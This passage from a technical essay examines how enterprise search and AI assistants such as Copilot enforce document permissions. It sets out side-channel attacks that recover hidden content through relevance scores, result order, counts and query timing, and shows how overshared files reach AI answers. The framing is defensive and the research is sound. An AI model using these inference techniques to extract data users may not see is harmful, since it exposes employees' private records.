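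OpenAI had withdrawn sync by late October. Its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that sync is no longer available, whether an administrator or an individual user set it up, and that members can connect Google Drive for live access. Microsoft's May warning about ChatGPT's synced copies is now out of date. OpenAI gives no reason for the change, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that stale permissions had caused harm.

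With live access, each user signs in to the source system, and ChatGPT works within that person's permissions. OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT cannot use files that the connected Google account cannot open, and its *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* states the same for Microsoft accounts. The SharePoint connector requests the Files.Read.All permission, but here it covers only the files that the signed-in user can open.

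ChatGPT's SharePoint connector also searches Excel files, which Copilot's semantic index skips. If the company connected ChatGPT to its SharePoint files, the Pay 2026 spreadsheet lost that accidental protection. Sam can then find it if the folder's permissions are too wide, even if nobody made a PDF of it.

### What does live access leave unsolved?

A federated connector relies on the source system's own search, which may also use copied permissions. The source checks the user's rights again when the connector opens the file, but by then the search results may have revealed a title or an excerpt, as probably happened with Claude in Microsoft's May test.

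Federated search can also make answers worse, because each system scores its own results and the scores are not comparable. Hawking notes that the best match from one source can be weaker than the fiftieth from another. A language model that receives a few passages from each of five systems may therefore get several poor passages and miss a good one.

Late binding requires more permission checks when the model decides how often to search. An assistant that runs eight searches to answer one question would need about 4,000 checks if its user is allowed to read 2% of the matches. The builder therefore has a reason to copy the permissions and accept that the copies will sometimes be out of date.

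A stale permission does more damage in an AI assistant than in a list of search results. If Sam had lost access to Pay 2026 that morning, an early-binding search engine might still have shown its title and a line of text. But when Sam clicked on it, the server that held the file would have denied the request, so the click provided a late-binding check that nobody had to build. Funnelback kept this protection by switching off its cached copies of documents whenever it enforced permissions. The chunks in a synced RAG system's index are in effect cached copies, and the model answers Sam from them without contacting the server. A builder can restore the protection by checking with the source of each retrieved chunk that Sam still has access before the model sees it. This takes only a few checks if the stored permissions have already removed most of the forbidden files.

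Klein's made-up-word test, adapted for an assistant, can also measure the delay. An administrator gives a test account access to a document about an invented project, checks that the assistant can answer a question from it, then withdraws the access and repeats the question until the assistant can no longer answer. It is worth timing this separately for changes to the file's own permissions, changes to its folder and removal of the account from a group, since these can reach the index by different routes. Each attempt should start a new conversation, because the old one may still contain the text.

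## Can a search system leak a document it never shows?

Suppose HR sets the permissions on Pay 2026 correctly and the search engine enforces them, so the file never appears in Sam's results. Sam may still be able to find out what is in it. Keyword engines usually weight words by their rarity across the whole index, including files Sam can't open, so the scores of Sam's own files depend partly on the words in Pay 2026.

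Büttcher and Clarke described this leak in 2005. It affects any engine that ranks all the matches before removing the forbidden ones, as late binding does.

### How does a score give away a hidden file?

The attacker can be an ordinary user who saves files and searches. In Büttcher and Clarke's formula, a word's weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of files in the index and n is the number that contain the word. For a one-word search, a file's score is this weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the file's length and how often the word occurs in it. If the attacker saves files of equal length that each contain the search word once, they all have the same factor, so any difference in their scores comes from n.

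Sam invents two words that nobody else would use, then saves one file containing the first word and two files containing the second. A search for the first word gives a score of 10, and a search for the second gives 9. With base-2 logarithms, doubling the number of files that contain a word lowers its weight by exactly 1, so if the index holds N files, the two weights are log₂N and log₂N − 1. Their ratio is 10 to 9 only if log₂N is 10, so the index holds 2¹⁰ = 1,024 files.

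Sam then saves a file containing the word "redundancies", searches for it and gets a score of 7. That is 3 below the score for a word in a single file, so 2³ = 8 files contain it. One of them is Sam's own. If Sam can open none of the others, seven hidden files mention redundancies. (The factor happens to be 1 here. With any other factor, the scores would all be larger or smaller in proportion, and Sam could work out the factor once N is known.)

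Büttcher and Clarke argued that word counts can reveal what private files contain. Their example is an industrial spy who knows that a company is developing a chemical process and watches how often the names of likely compounds occur in its files. After a while, the spy knows which chemicals the process uses without reading any of the files.

The leak is worse if the engine accepts phrase searches. Sam could test whether any hidden file contains "Reyes 84,000", then try "Reyes 85,000", and so on. Someone who knows a few words of a hidden file could test every possible next word and gradually reconstruct the whole text, though Büttcher and Clarke acknowledged that this might take a long time.

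### Does it help to hide the scores?

An engine that lists results in order without showing scores can still reveal how many files contain a word. Suppose Sam saves one file containing "redundancies" and 1,000 files containing an invented word, then searches for both words at once. The engine gives more weight to the rarer word, so if the "redundancies" file comes first, at most 1,000 files contain that word. Sam can then change how many files contain the invented word to find the point where the order flips. Halving the range each time gives the exact number in about ten searches.

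For more common words, Sam can use files with two words each. The weights are logarithms, so adding them amounts to multiplying the counts. Suppose 11,000 files contain the word of interest, and Sam has 1,000 files that each contain the same two invented words, so the product of those two words' counts is 1,000,000. Sam's test file contains the word of interest and a third invented word, and Sam varies the number of files that contain the third word. At 91 files, the product for the test file's words is 1,001,000, and the test file ranks below the others. At 90, the product is 990,000, and the test file moves to the top. The word of interest must therefore occur in 10,990 to 11,111 files. Büttcher and Clarke got this range while allowing the attacker only 2,000 files.

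They suspected that Apple's Spotlight had the problem, because it used one index for all users and removed the files a user wasn't allowed to read only at the end of a search. They could not confirm this because they did not know Spotlight's ranking formula.

### Counting only what the user may read

Büttcher and Clarke's fix was to apply permissions before the engine counts anything. For each search, the engine works out which files the user may read and ignores the word-list entries for all other files. It then calculates N, n and the average file length from the remaining entries. If Sam saves a file containing "redundancies" and searches for that word, the engine counts one file, even if the word also appears in HR files that Sam can't read.

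The timing tests used 528,155 files and 100 queries. When the user could read everything, the new method made searches take 54% longer if the engine had to load the word lists from disk and 74% longer if the lists were already in memory. When the user could read only a tenth of the files, the method was 18% faster from disk and 36% faster from memory, because the engine had fewer files to score. An improved version, which applied the permissions later but still before the counting, was 12–17% slower for users who could read everything and 20–39% faster for those who could read a tenth. The method therefore slows searches most for people who may read nearly everything, and few files need to be hidden from them.

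The engine also had to keep 32 bytes of permission data in memory for each file. Büttcher and Clarke worried about systems with a few million files, which would need around 100 megabytes. That was a lot in 2005 but is hardly an obstacle now.

Early binding doesn't automatically include this fix. An engine can add Sam's groups to the query, which keeps Pay 2026 out of the results, and still weight words using counts from the whole index. *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. A filter limited two users, Alice and Bob, to searching their own documents. Alice's score for a word still fell when Bob added documents containing it, and returned to its old value when he deleted them.

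### Did the attack work on real services?

Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier attack that had exploited the leak in practice. The leak is harder to exploit on large services because their ranking formulas are secret and scores fluctuate as other customers add files. Many services also divide the index into shards, parts that keep their own counts, so a document affects only the scores in its own shard.

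The researchers did not need to know the scoring formula for their attack, STRESS. They put a word of interest and a long random string in one of their own documents and searched for each. If the word scored clearly lower, another document in the same shard contained it. To cover a whole service, they created documents until they had one in every shard they could find.

| Service | What it offered | Shards found | What the researchers recovered |
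|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Code hosting | 191, in 104 hours | All 50 planted words in each of 50 trials, with no false alarms |
| Orchestrate.io | A database for web and mobile apps | 50, in 12 hours | The same |
| Xen.do | One search across a person's Gmail, Dropbox and other accounts | 4 | The number of planted documents containing a word, usually exactly or within one |

The researchers planted the words in test accounts they controlled and avoided looking for other customers' secrets, so the study shows what an attacker could have learned, not what anyone did learn.

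Of the three, Xen.do most resembles the tools that companies now connect to AI assistants. It copied people's files from more than 35 services, including Google Drive and Salesforce, into indexes that all its customers shared.

False alarms limit the attack. On GitHub, random strings of four or five characters were almost always present in somebody else's files, so finding "Reyes" there would not show that the target's files contained it. Fewer than 0.5% of random strings of nine or more characters were present. An index that serves a single company holds far fewer files, so a short word probably reveals more there.

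Wang and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew a credit card's first six and last four digits could find the rest in under a day with one GitHub account, if the number was in a known shard. They mention a million combinations and put the rate at about 120,000 guesses a day. Card numbers contain a check digit that rules out nine combinations in ten, so an attacker who skipped those would have only 100,000 to try.

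In a brief test, the attack worked on GitHub's website even though the site showed only the order of results, not their scores. The attack failed on Orchestrate.io, apparently because that service weighted words differently depending on their position in the query.

Xen.do removed scores from its results as soon as the researchers reported the problem. GitHub passed the report to Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch. Elastic suggested giving each customer a separate index but admitted that large services might find this too expensive. Orchestrate.io's owner shut the service down in March 2017.

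Wang and colleagues proposed taking the word counts from public text, which uses fewer resources. They replaced the real counts for a collection of about 530,000 documents with counts from the published emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and ran 150 test queries. Under BM25, the share of relevant documents among the first five results fell from 44% to 43%. Word counts for the whole English Wikipedia would take up about 250 megabytes. The test covered only ordinary English, so the remedy is less certain to work for program code or a company's internal jargon.

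### Rebuilding hidden text

STRESS could test only whole words that the attacker had already guessed. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, removed that limit by using searches that complete a word as the user types it. The scores in such a search can reveal whether any hidden word begins with certain letters, so an attacker can recover a password or a name piece by piece.

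Researchers ran the attack on recent versions of Elasticsearch and of OpenSearch, a product derived from it. From 100 hidden documents, the attack recovered every indexed word, and every sequence of up to four words, in about an hour. An attacker can join overlapping sequences into approximate text. The attacker must be able to add documents, run this kind of search and see the scores, and can recover word sequences only if the operator has set up a special index for search-as-you-type. The attack on 100 documents also needed almost six million queries, which an administrator watching the logs ought to notice.

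Espiritu works at MongoDB, which sells a competing database, but the paper describes the method in enough detail for others to check it. The researchers found no evidence that GitHub had fixed its search after the 2017 report.

Their other target, the database PostgreSQL, leaks information about hidden rows through how long queries take. PostgreSQL can restrict each user to certain rows of a table, but for speed it sometimes finds the rows that match a query before checking whether the user may see them. A query that matches a hidden row takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing, because the permission check takes time. In a test hospital database with a million patients, a doctor who was allowed to see only one clinic could recover 99.99% of the Social Security numbers in about two and a half hours.

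Row restrictions keep hidden rows out of the results, but the time a query takes can still depend on those rows. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, therefore overstates the case when it says that enforcing permissions inside the database engine, for example with such restrictions, eliminates leaks between customers entirely. Espiritu and Cash stopped the leak in their test by rebuilding the index so that PostgreSQL looked only at rows from the doctor's own clinic from the start, and the attack then did no better than guessing. Their change works only for permissions simple enough to build into an index.

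### Can a count reveal a record?

The total at the top of a results page can also leak information about hidden documents. KMWorld's *Search and Security Management*, a white paper by the search company ISYS, describes a search that reports ten matching documents and then lists three. It warns that counts, especially those beside filters such as department or year, should not disclose how often a word occurs in files the user isn't allowed to see. ISYS recommended early binding, which can produce accurate totals without extra checks. ServiceNow, which sells companies software for managing IT requests, HR cases and other records, says the counts beside filters in its AI Search can still exceed the number of results shown when the system falls back on late binding.

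ServiceNow had a more serious problem with counts elsewhere in its product, on the pages that list records. Varonis' *Count(er) Strike* (2025) reports that when a user failed certain permission conditions, these pages hid the records but still showed how many there were and noted that security rules had removed them. If the user filtered the list, the total changed to match.

Suppose Sam could filter a table of pay records by name and minimum salary. A search for Reyes with a minimum of 65,536 would return a total of 1 if Reyes earned at least that much and 0 if not. Each further search could halve the remaining range, so seventeen searches would be enough to find any whole-number salary below 131,072. Varonis used a similar method on text, one character at a time, and wrote that a script could copy entire tables. It also found that several Fortune 500 companies let anyone register for an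 account, which was all the access an attacker needed to start.

Varonis sells data security products, but ServiceNow also supports its central claim. In NVD's *CVE 2025 3648*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, ServiceNow states that under certain permission settings, users could infer data "not intended to be accessible to them". Varonis reported the flaw in February 2024, ServiceNow issued a security update in May 2025, and the entry was published on 8 July. Varonis knew of no attacks before the update.

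ServiceNow's remedies include separate permissions for queries, which let a company block filters such as "starts with" or "greater than" for users who may still look up an exact value. ServiceNow also added filters that remove forbidden records as part of the query and suppress the message about missing rows.

### Which of these leaks survive in vector search?

In an embedding search, the similarity between a question and a chunk depends only on their two embeddings, not on word counts. In the two-number example, "What are people earning?" and "Annual base pay by employee" have a similarity of 0.99 whether the index holds ten other chunks or ten million. So no matter how many files Sam saves, he can't learn anything about Pay 2026 from their scores. A pure vector search doesn't have the leak that Büttcher and Clarke found.

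Hybrid retrieval can reveal that hidden documents exist through its scores. A common way to merge the keyword and embedding rankings is to give each document 1/(60 + its rank) points from each list. If a visible file ranks first for keywords, it gets 1/61 from that list, or 0.0164. If two hidden files rank above it and the system removes them only after ranking, it gets 1/63, or 0.0159. Anyone who sees the merged score can tell that two hidden files matched the query better.

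*Entity-Collision* (2026) reports a leak of this kind in a memory system for AI agents. The keyword search and the vector search both scanned every agent's stored notes, so an agent could tell from the ranks of its results whether other agents had notes on a subject. The developers fixed this by removing the notes the agent was not allowed to see and then renumbering the remaining results. They then checked that one agent got identical rankings and scores with and without another agent's notes in the system.

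The order of results still seems able to leak information about other people's notes, although the paper considers the leak closed. The system merges results by rank and never by raw keyword score, but the ranks come from those scores, which still depend on everyone's notes. Suppose Alice has one note that mentions a merger and another that mentions a lawsuit, and she searches for both words. The note with the rarer word comes first. If Bob stores fifty notes about a lawsuit, that word becomes common and Alice's merger note can move to the top. Replacing scores with ranks preserves the new order, so Alice can learn about Bob's notes just as Sam learned about redundancies from the order of results. This can happen only if the search returns notes that contain just one of the words, and the developers' tests may not have included such a case.

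Vector search can also leak through an empty result list. Unless the operator sets a minimum score, every question should produce a full list. Suppose the system picks the ten closest chunks and then removes those that Sam may not read. Sam gets ten results when asking about the canteen, but none when asking what Reyes earns, because all ten of the closest chunks came from Pay 2026. In a keyword search, an empty list usually means that no file contains the words, but here it means that something hidden is closer to the question than anything Sam may read.

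Systems often fetch extra chunks to make up for those they remove. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a paper on hiding newly added documents until someone has checked them, shows when this fails. If the system needs k chunks and fetches α times as many, the list comes up short when the hidden share exceeds 1 − 1/α. With ten chunks needed and fifty fetched, the threshold is 80%, so the list comes up short if at least 41 chunks are hidden. Hiding the thirty chunks of Pay 2026 would leave twenty for Sam, enough to fill the list, but a folder with several such files could still empty it. Removing forbidden chunks before the search avoids the problem, though it can make some searches less accurate.

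An operator can check for all these effects with the Alice and Bob experiment, by running a set of searches as Alice, adding documents that only Bob may read, and running the searches again. If nothing else changed in between, any change in the scores, order or number of results comes from documents Alice can't see. Two-word searches are worth including, for the reason above.

### Is a particular document in the collection?

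Sometimes the fact that a company holds a document is itself sensitive. A former employee with an old email might want to know whether the legal department has found it too. He could ask the assistant questions that only this email would answer and look for signs of it in the results. Researchers call this a membership inference attack.

If the system removes forbidden chunks before running a vector search, the email can't affect his results and the test fails. The collections most at risk are therefore those that many people are allowed to search but nobody is allowed to browse, such as the old customer tickets behind a support chatbot.

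One defence is to add random noise to the similarity scores before choosing the top-k, so that no single document makes much difference. The standard measure of this protection is ε (epsilon). At ε = 1, adding one document makes any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny chance of failure. Burnat (2026) points out in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* that this guarantee usually covers a single account, but an attacker can open several. Averaging the results from k accounts shrinks the noise by a factor of √k, so ε grows from 1 to about 3.2 for ten accounts and 7.1 for fifty. At 3.2, one document can make an outcome about 24 times as likely.

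Burnat tested this by simulation. Each result below is the probability that the attacker's measurement is higher when the document is present than when it is absent, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the attacker sees | ε per account | Questions per account | 1 account | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noisy score of the document | 4 | 10,000 | 0.531 | 0.638 |
| Whether the document is in the top five, among about 50 | 16 | 200 | 0.598 | 0.814 |
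| Whether the document is in the top five, among a million | 16 | 200 | 0.500 | 0.539 |

Pooling accounts clearly helps when the attacker sees the scores or the collection is small. Burnat concludes that attackers who see only the top results of a large collection learn almost nothing, but this may be due more to the added noise than to the size of the collection. By the paper's formula, the noise in the last two tests had a standard deviation of about 29, while similarity scores lie between −1 and 1. The top five passages out of a million were therefore practically random, and such a search would be useless. An ordinary assistant adds no noise, so a question copied from a document would probably bring that document to the top of the results.

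## Why do correct permissions still expose files?

A search system can apply every permission correctly, leak nothing through scores or counts, and still show Sam the pay list if the ACL on Pay 2026 lets all 900 employees open it. Oversharing like this usually builds up over years from small decisions that each saved somebody time.

### How do permissions become too wide?

The widest access usually comes from company-wide groups. SharePoint has a built-in group called "Everyone except external users", which contains every employee. In the Pay 2026 case, an entry for that group left over from the floor plans would open the pay list to all staff, even though the analyst never made a decision about access. Microsoft says that people "don't always pay attention" to the permissions of the place where they save a file, and that some would rather share with large groups than name individuals.

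Correcting a site's permissions doesn't always correct those of its folders. An owner can stop a folder from inheriting the site's permissions, which administrators call breaking inheritance. If HR then removes the all-staff group from the site, the group stays in the folder's own ACL. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, an article for IT staff, lists common faults, including folders that are open to more people than the restricted library around them. It also mentions employees who change jobs and keep their old access "for a while", until IT forgets about it.

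An earlier Petri article attributes other faults to companies moving documents from old file servers to SharePoint without paying much attention to permissions. It adds that everyone in a Microsoft 365 team can open every document on the team's site, and that people easily forget who is in the team, including guests.

Old company-wide links matter less for Copilot, because it uses a linked file only for employees who have clicked the link. Microsoft also counts a link as clicked when someone sends it to individuals by Outlook email or Teams chat, for up to 100 recipients. In an online discussion opened by Gilbert (2025), a Microsoft employee confirmed that files open to the all-staff group can appear in Copilot without any click.

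| How HR gave access to the pay list | Who may open it | For whom Copilot can use it |
|---|---|---|
| All-staff group on the folder | All 900 employees | All 900 |
| Company-wide link, emailed to 40 people | Any employee with the link | Those 40, even if they never open it |
| Company-wide link, posted in a Teams channel | Any employee with the link | Each employee who clicks it |

An administrator with limited time should therefore start with the group entries.

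### Why did nobody notice?

A permission that is too broad causes no error message. Nobody in facilities has a reason to go through HR's folders, and an employee who comes across the pay list may prefer to keep quiet. In Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024), one commenter doubted that employees who had read the chief executive's emails would mention it. A company that had received no complaints therefore knew very little about who was reading which files.

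The problem first appeared in company search engines. In 2008 Mark Bennett and Miles Kehoe of New Idea Engineering, a firm that worked on company search, told a conference audience that they would be amazed at what they could find on their own networks. Notes on the blog KM Space list search terms the two suggested, including "confidential", "salaries" and "performance review".

The test takes a few minutes. An administrator should run it from an ordinary employee's account, because an administrator's account may be entitled to see the results. The test finds only files that contain the chosen words, so it would miss a plan for job cuts titled "Project Heron" if its writers called them "transitions" throughout.

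### How did Microsoft answer complaints about Delve?

Microsoft's Delve, launched in 2014, could show people such files without a search. It gave each Office 365 user a page of documents chosen based on whom they worked with and what those colleagues were working on. Microsoft's *Office Delve discover exactly what you need when you need it* (2015) promised that Delve "never changes any permissions", so people would see only what they could already open.

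Customers were alarmed anyway. The analyst Helm (December 2015), in *Delve and Office Graph*, advised organisations to consider limiting Delve until they understood the security and privacy risks. In January 2017, Microsoft repeated in *Understanding security and privacy of Delve and intelligent experiences in Office 365* that Delve changed no permissions, and told customers who noticed unintended exposure to check the permissions they had set. A whole organisation or a single user could opt out, but Microsoft recommended against it.

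One reply came from Rajesh Haridas, whose contractor had called to say she could see HR forms and invoices from his OneDrive, Microsoft's storage for personal work files. Haridas believed he hadn't shared them with anyone. Another forum member suggested checking a folder called "Shared with everyone". Haridas promised to look into it but did not say what he found.

Portman (2019), who worked for an education organisation, reported turning Delve off because staff could open one another's recent documents, including files belonging to groups they had not joined. Portman gave the example of a two-person HR team that held confidential files on all staff. The groups were probably public, a setting that lets every employee open a group's files without joining it.

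Neither complaint shows that Delve ignored a permission, and Petri also blames the permissions, so Microsoft's answer was probably accurate. But it didn't help customers much, because they were learning about the faults from people who had already seen the files.

Many customers wanted something between leaving Delve on and turning it off. According to SharePoint Europe, they asked how to run a pilot or exclude HR and senior executives, but enforcing either required custom work or third-party tools. SharePoint specialists found a property called HideFromDelve that kept a document out of Delve but left it in ordinary search. Petri thought this was better than hiding whole sites from search, which would also hide them from company lawyers collecting documents for a case. Microsoft later set Delve's retirement for December 2024, by which time Copilot was causing the same complaints.

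### What does searching by meaning add?

Sam could have found the pay list by typing "salary" into a keyword engine, but would have had to be curious about other people's pay, and perhaps bold enough to search for it on a work computer. Semantic retrieval can bring up the file when Sam is looking for something else.

Suppose Sam asks, "How do I ask for a raise?" The company's index holds 10,000 files, of which 1,000 contain "ask" and 100 contain "raise". With the base-10 logarithms from the first section, "ask" has a weight of 1 and "raise" a weight of 2. The other words are too common to matter. For the semantic search, let the first number in each embedding stand for how much a text is about pay and the second for how much it is about making requests. The question is at (3, 2). Sam has permission to open all three of these texts:

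| Text | Keyword score | Pay | Requests | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To ask for a repair, raise a ticket | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.55 |
| Ask your manager for a pay review | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.98 |
| Annual base pay, facilities staff | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.94 |

The keyword engine puts the repair instructions first and omits the pay list, which contains neither word. The semantic search puts the pay list second, close behind the page that Sam needs. A system that passes the eight or ten best chunks to the model will very likely include it, and the model might then advise Sam to mention that a colleague in facilities earns 84,000, even though Sam asked only about the procedure.

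The positions in the table are invented, but Petri describes a similar case in which a finance analyst asks Copilot to summarise trends in pay and it brings up a spreadsheet of payroll bonuses. She could always have opened the spreadsheet but had never looked for it.

A comic video that appeared on TikTok on 1 December 2026 has a similar plot. Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals, and Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and tells her that her job ends in February. The story is fictional, but John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, quotes Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, who said he had seen "many cases" in which AI agents revealed information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells security for AI agents, and Bargury gave no details of the cases.

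Semantic retrieval also makes a discreet file name less useful. Petri had suggested calling a document "Document 001" instead of "Potential Merger with Acme Corporation", so that people who could see only its title would learn nothing. This still works for those people, but it doesn't stop a search from matching the document's contents, as Yale found when it relied on innocuous names. A code name inside the text also offers less protection against semantic search, since the surrounding sentences still describe a merger.

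Agents further reduce the effort of finding files by searching several times for one request. A nosy employee usually gives up after opening twenty dull folders, but Bargury pointed out that agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

### How often has Copilot exposed overshared files?

Microsoft calls oversharing "one of the most common risks" organisations encounter when they deploy Copilot, but does not say how common it is. No regulator or auditor appears to have published a figure either.

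The best-known account comes from Business Insider, which Slashdot quoted in November 2024. Some companies had given all staff access to their HR software because choosing individuals was too much trouble. After they deployed Copilot, employees could read HR documents or an executive's inbox. "All of a sudden Joe Blow can see the CEO's emails," said a Microsoft employee familiar with the complaints. This is good evidence that some customers had the problem, but it doesn't show how many.

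Surveys by the research firm Gartner mostly measure hesitation about deploying Copilot. Finnegan reports that in one survey of 132 IT leaders, 40% had delayed Copilot by three months or more because of oversharing. In August 2024, *Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Goss, Cain and Roth, 2024) reported that 60% of respondents were running pilots and only 6% were moving to a large-scale deployment. But 57% said that employees' interest in Copilot faded quickly, so security was not the only reason for going slowly. Moore (2025), in *Gartner*, reports that by 2025, 40% of the 187 leaders in another Gartner survey were still running pilots. The analyst presenting that result said it was hard to show that a full deployment would pay for itself.

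Most of the other figures come from companies that sell software for managing or securing this kind of data:

- ShareGate's *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents* (2026) surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders. In 29% of organisations, AI tools had surfaced sensitive data they should not have accessed, yet 93% of the leaders were confident in their controls.
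- CoreView found that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*. Of these, 73% feared that it would bring up confidential information, which works out at about half of all the organisations surveyed.
- Syskit found that only 43% had thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*. Schafer (2026), in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, adds that Syskit questioned 327 decision-makers in the US and UK, and that 76% had already deployed or piloted such tools.
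- Concentric AI reported that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025).

The Concentric figure sounds the most dramatic but is the least useful, because it includes HR staff using HR files, which is what customers pay for. Only ShareGate's figure measures exposures that had already happened. It may be too low, since IT leaders can't report exposures that employees kept quiet about, or too high, since it covers all AI tools and perhaps faults other than oversharing. It also comes from a press release for a company that benefits from alarm. Still, if even half of those 29% were right, many companies have had such an exposure. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, reports over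 30 million paid Copilot users.

### What have companies done about it?

In February 2006, Cleveland State University and the manufacturer Johnson Controls banned Google Desktop 3, a program that let people search their own computers (Williams 2006, *University, Manufacturing Company Ban Google Desktop 3*). One of its features kept copies of users' files on Google's servers for up to 30 days. Gartner called this an "unacceptable security risk" for many companies. Google agreed that it might be a concern for businesses (Sutherland 2006, *Google Admits Security Risks*) and recommended its version for companies, in which administrators could switch the feature off (Google 2006). A Google representative said in Information Security News that "the burden falls on enterprises to look after security issues". Google had said much the same about exposed websites in 2001.

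Axios' *Scoop* reported in March 2024 that the US House of Representatives had banned its staff from using Copilot. According to TechRadar's *US Congress bans staff from using Microsoft Copilot*, the ban covered the commercial versions, and the House would evaluate a government version when one became available.

These bans are poor models for dealing with oversharing. The Google Desktop ban was about copies leaving the organisation, and the House was willing to consider a version of Copilot that met federal security requirements. That version would still answer from any folder that all staff can open. Portman's decision to turn off Delve is a closer comparison. It made the HR files hard to find again, but anyone who knew where they were could still open them. If a company bans Copilot without changing who can open its files, they will become easy to find again when it connects a different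 assistant to them.

A limited pilot is a milder response. Copilot is licensed per user, so a company can easily start with a few people, which Delve's customers had found difficult. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025) describes Microsoft's recommended pilot, which gives some users Copilot on up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, formerly Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) also recommends starting with a few licences and turning on Restricted Content Discovery for any doubtful site.

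Microsoft says the pilot can help reveal oversharing, among other things. But if the company running it has chosen sites because they are low-risk, it will learn whether Copilot is useful but very little about what Copilot would find elsewhere. To learn that, it would need to give a few trusted testers Copilot without the site restriction, on accounts with the same permissions as ordinary staff.

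Cleaning up permissions deals with the cause, but the tools for it were weak at first. In its 2024 guidance, Microsoft asked administrators to take control of permissions before enabling Copilot and offered reports on broad sharing during the previous 28 days. Such a report would not list access granted to the floor plans years ago. By September 2025 Minasyan could describe a report of current permissions, which counts how many people can open each site. Another check runs automatically every week, but by default it covers only the 100 most active sites, which are unlikely to include a forgotten folder. In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that administrators could ask an AI agent to find overshared sites.

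Microsoft has also changed the order of steps it recommends. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) advises customers to identify risky sites, restrict Copilot's use of them at once, and then correct the permissions. Petri gives similar advice because a company can't fix many years of files by hand. Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes everything except proper permissions as a "band-aid solution" or a refinement. That is true of Restricted Content Discovery, which leaves the files open, though Syskit sells software for managing permissions.

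Changing the defaults prevents some new oversharing. Administrators can make the default sharing link work only for named people, and can remove the all-staff group from the suggestions shown when somebody shares a file. Neither change affects access that people already have. Since March 2026 administrators have been able to make company-wide links expire, but nothing changes unless they set a limit, according to Microsoft's *Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links* (2026). Microsoft was due to finish introducing a single main link for each file by the end of November 2026. The owner can change who may use that link after sending it, so correcting a mistake no longer requires a new link.

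There seems to be no published evidence that any of these responses has reduced the number of people who see files not meant for them. The closest is a claim in Microsoft's *Copilot Oversharing Guidance Community Call* (2025) that its method sometimes allows deployment to a whole organisation in two to four weeks, but this measures only how quickly customers start using Copilot.

A company could collect better evidence by updating the 2008 test. It would set up an ordinary test account in each department and ask Copilot the same fifty questions from each, such as "What does my manager earn?" and "Which teams are shrinking next year?" The questions should include innocent ones like Sam's. The company would then list the files behind the answers and ask their owners whether they had meant that department to see them. Repeating the questions after the clean-up would show how many exposures it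 had removed. The company should also ask Priya's questions again to check that Copilot can still answer them.

### Does Copilot only reveal faults that already existed?

Petri's title expresses a common view that the customer had overshared files through its permissions and Copilot only found them. One Slashdot commenter compared blaming Microsoft to blaming Google when a company leaves its online storage open to the public. Another asked whether administrators should also remove the search commands from their Linux servers. Willison (2024), in *Top companies ground Microsoft Copilot over data governance concerns*, calls the problem "much more banal" than the usual fears about AI, since many companies lacked the right controls.

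Only a change of permissions will stop an employee who goes looking for the pay list, but permissions don't fully explain why the file became exposed. How hard a file is to find is also part of its protection. Bargury argues that the designers of company systems assumed that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". Redmond, who advises Copilot's customers, says their security before Copilot "happened through obscurity".

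A hypothetical example shows how much a file's exposure can depend on how hard it is to find. Suppose each of the 900 employees has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across the pay list in a year of ordinary browsing. The chance that anyone finds it in a given year is 1 − 0.9999⁹⁰⁰, or about 9%. Now suppose the ACL stays the same, but Copilot includes the list in answers to questions about raises and budgets, raising each employee's chance to 1 in 100. On average, about nine people a year will see it, and the chance that nobody does is roughly 1 in 8,000.

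Obscurity had been the main protection for overshared files, though the company could not measure it or rely on it. Turning on Copilot removed that protection from all of them at once. A company would normally consult HR before giving 900 people access to its pay records, and it makes sense to do the same before giving them a tool that will find those records.

Another Slashdot commenter compared exposed files in search results to a public fountain that dispenses poison, where taking down the "FREE WATER HERE" sign would not solve the problem. Removing a search listing does not secure the file, and the file's owner still has to do that. But the search engine could have checked the file for sensitive content before listing it.

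## Can permissions be enforced when search works by meaning?

Suppose HR has cleaned up its shared folder, and the ACL on the Pay 2026 PDF now gives access only to the HR group and the finance director. A keyword engine can apply that ACL easily because it keeps a list of files for each group, just as it does for each word. An embedding represents what a passage is about, not who can read it, so a pay table that only three people can read may get almost the same embedding as one open to all staff. A system that searches by meaning therefore has to store the ACL next to the embedding and apply it before, during or after the search for the nearest chunks.

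### How does a vector search move through the index?

The simplest method compares the question with every embedding. It never misses a close chunk, but in an index of a million chunks it makes a million comparisons per question. Most large systems use an approximate method instead, often HNSW, which links each embedding to its near neighbours.

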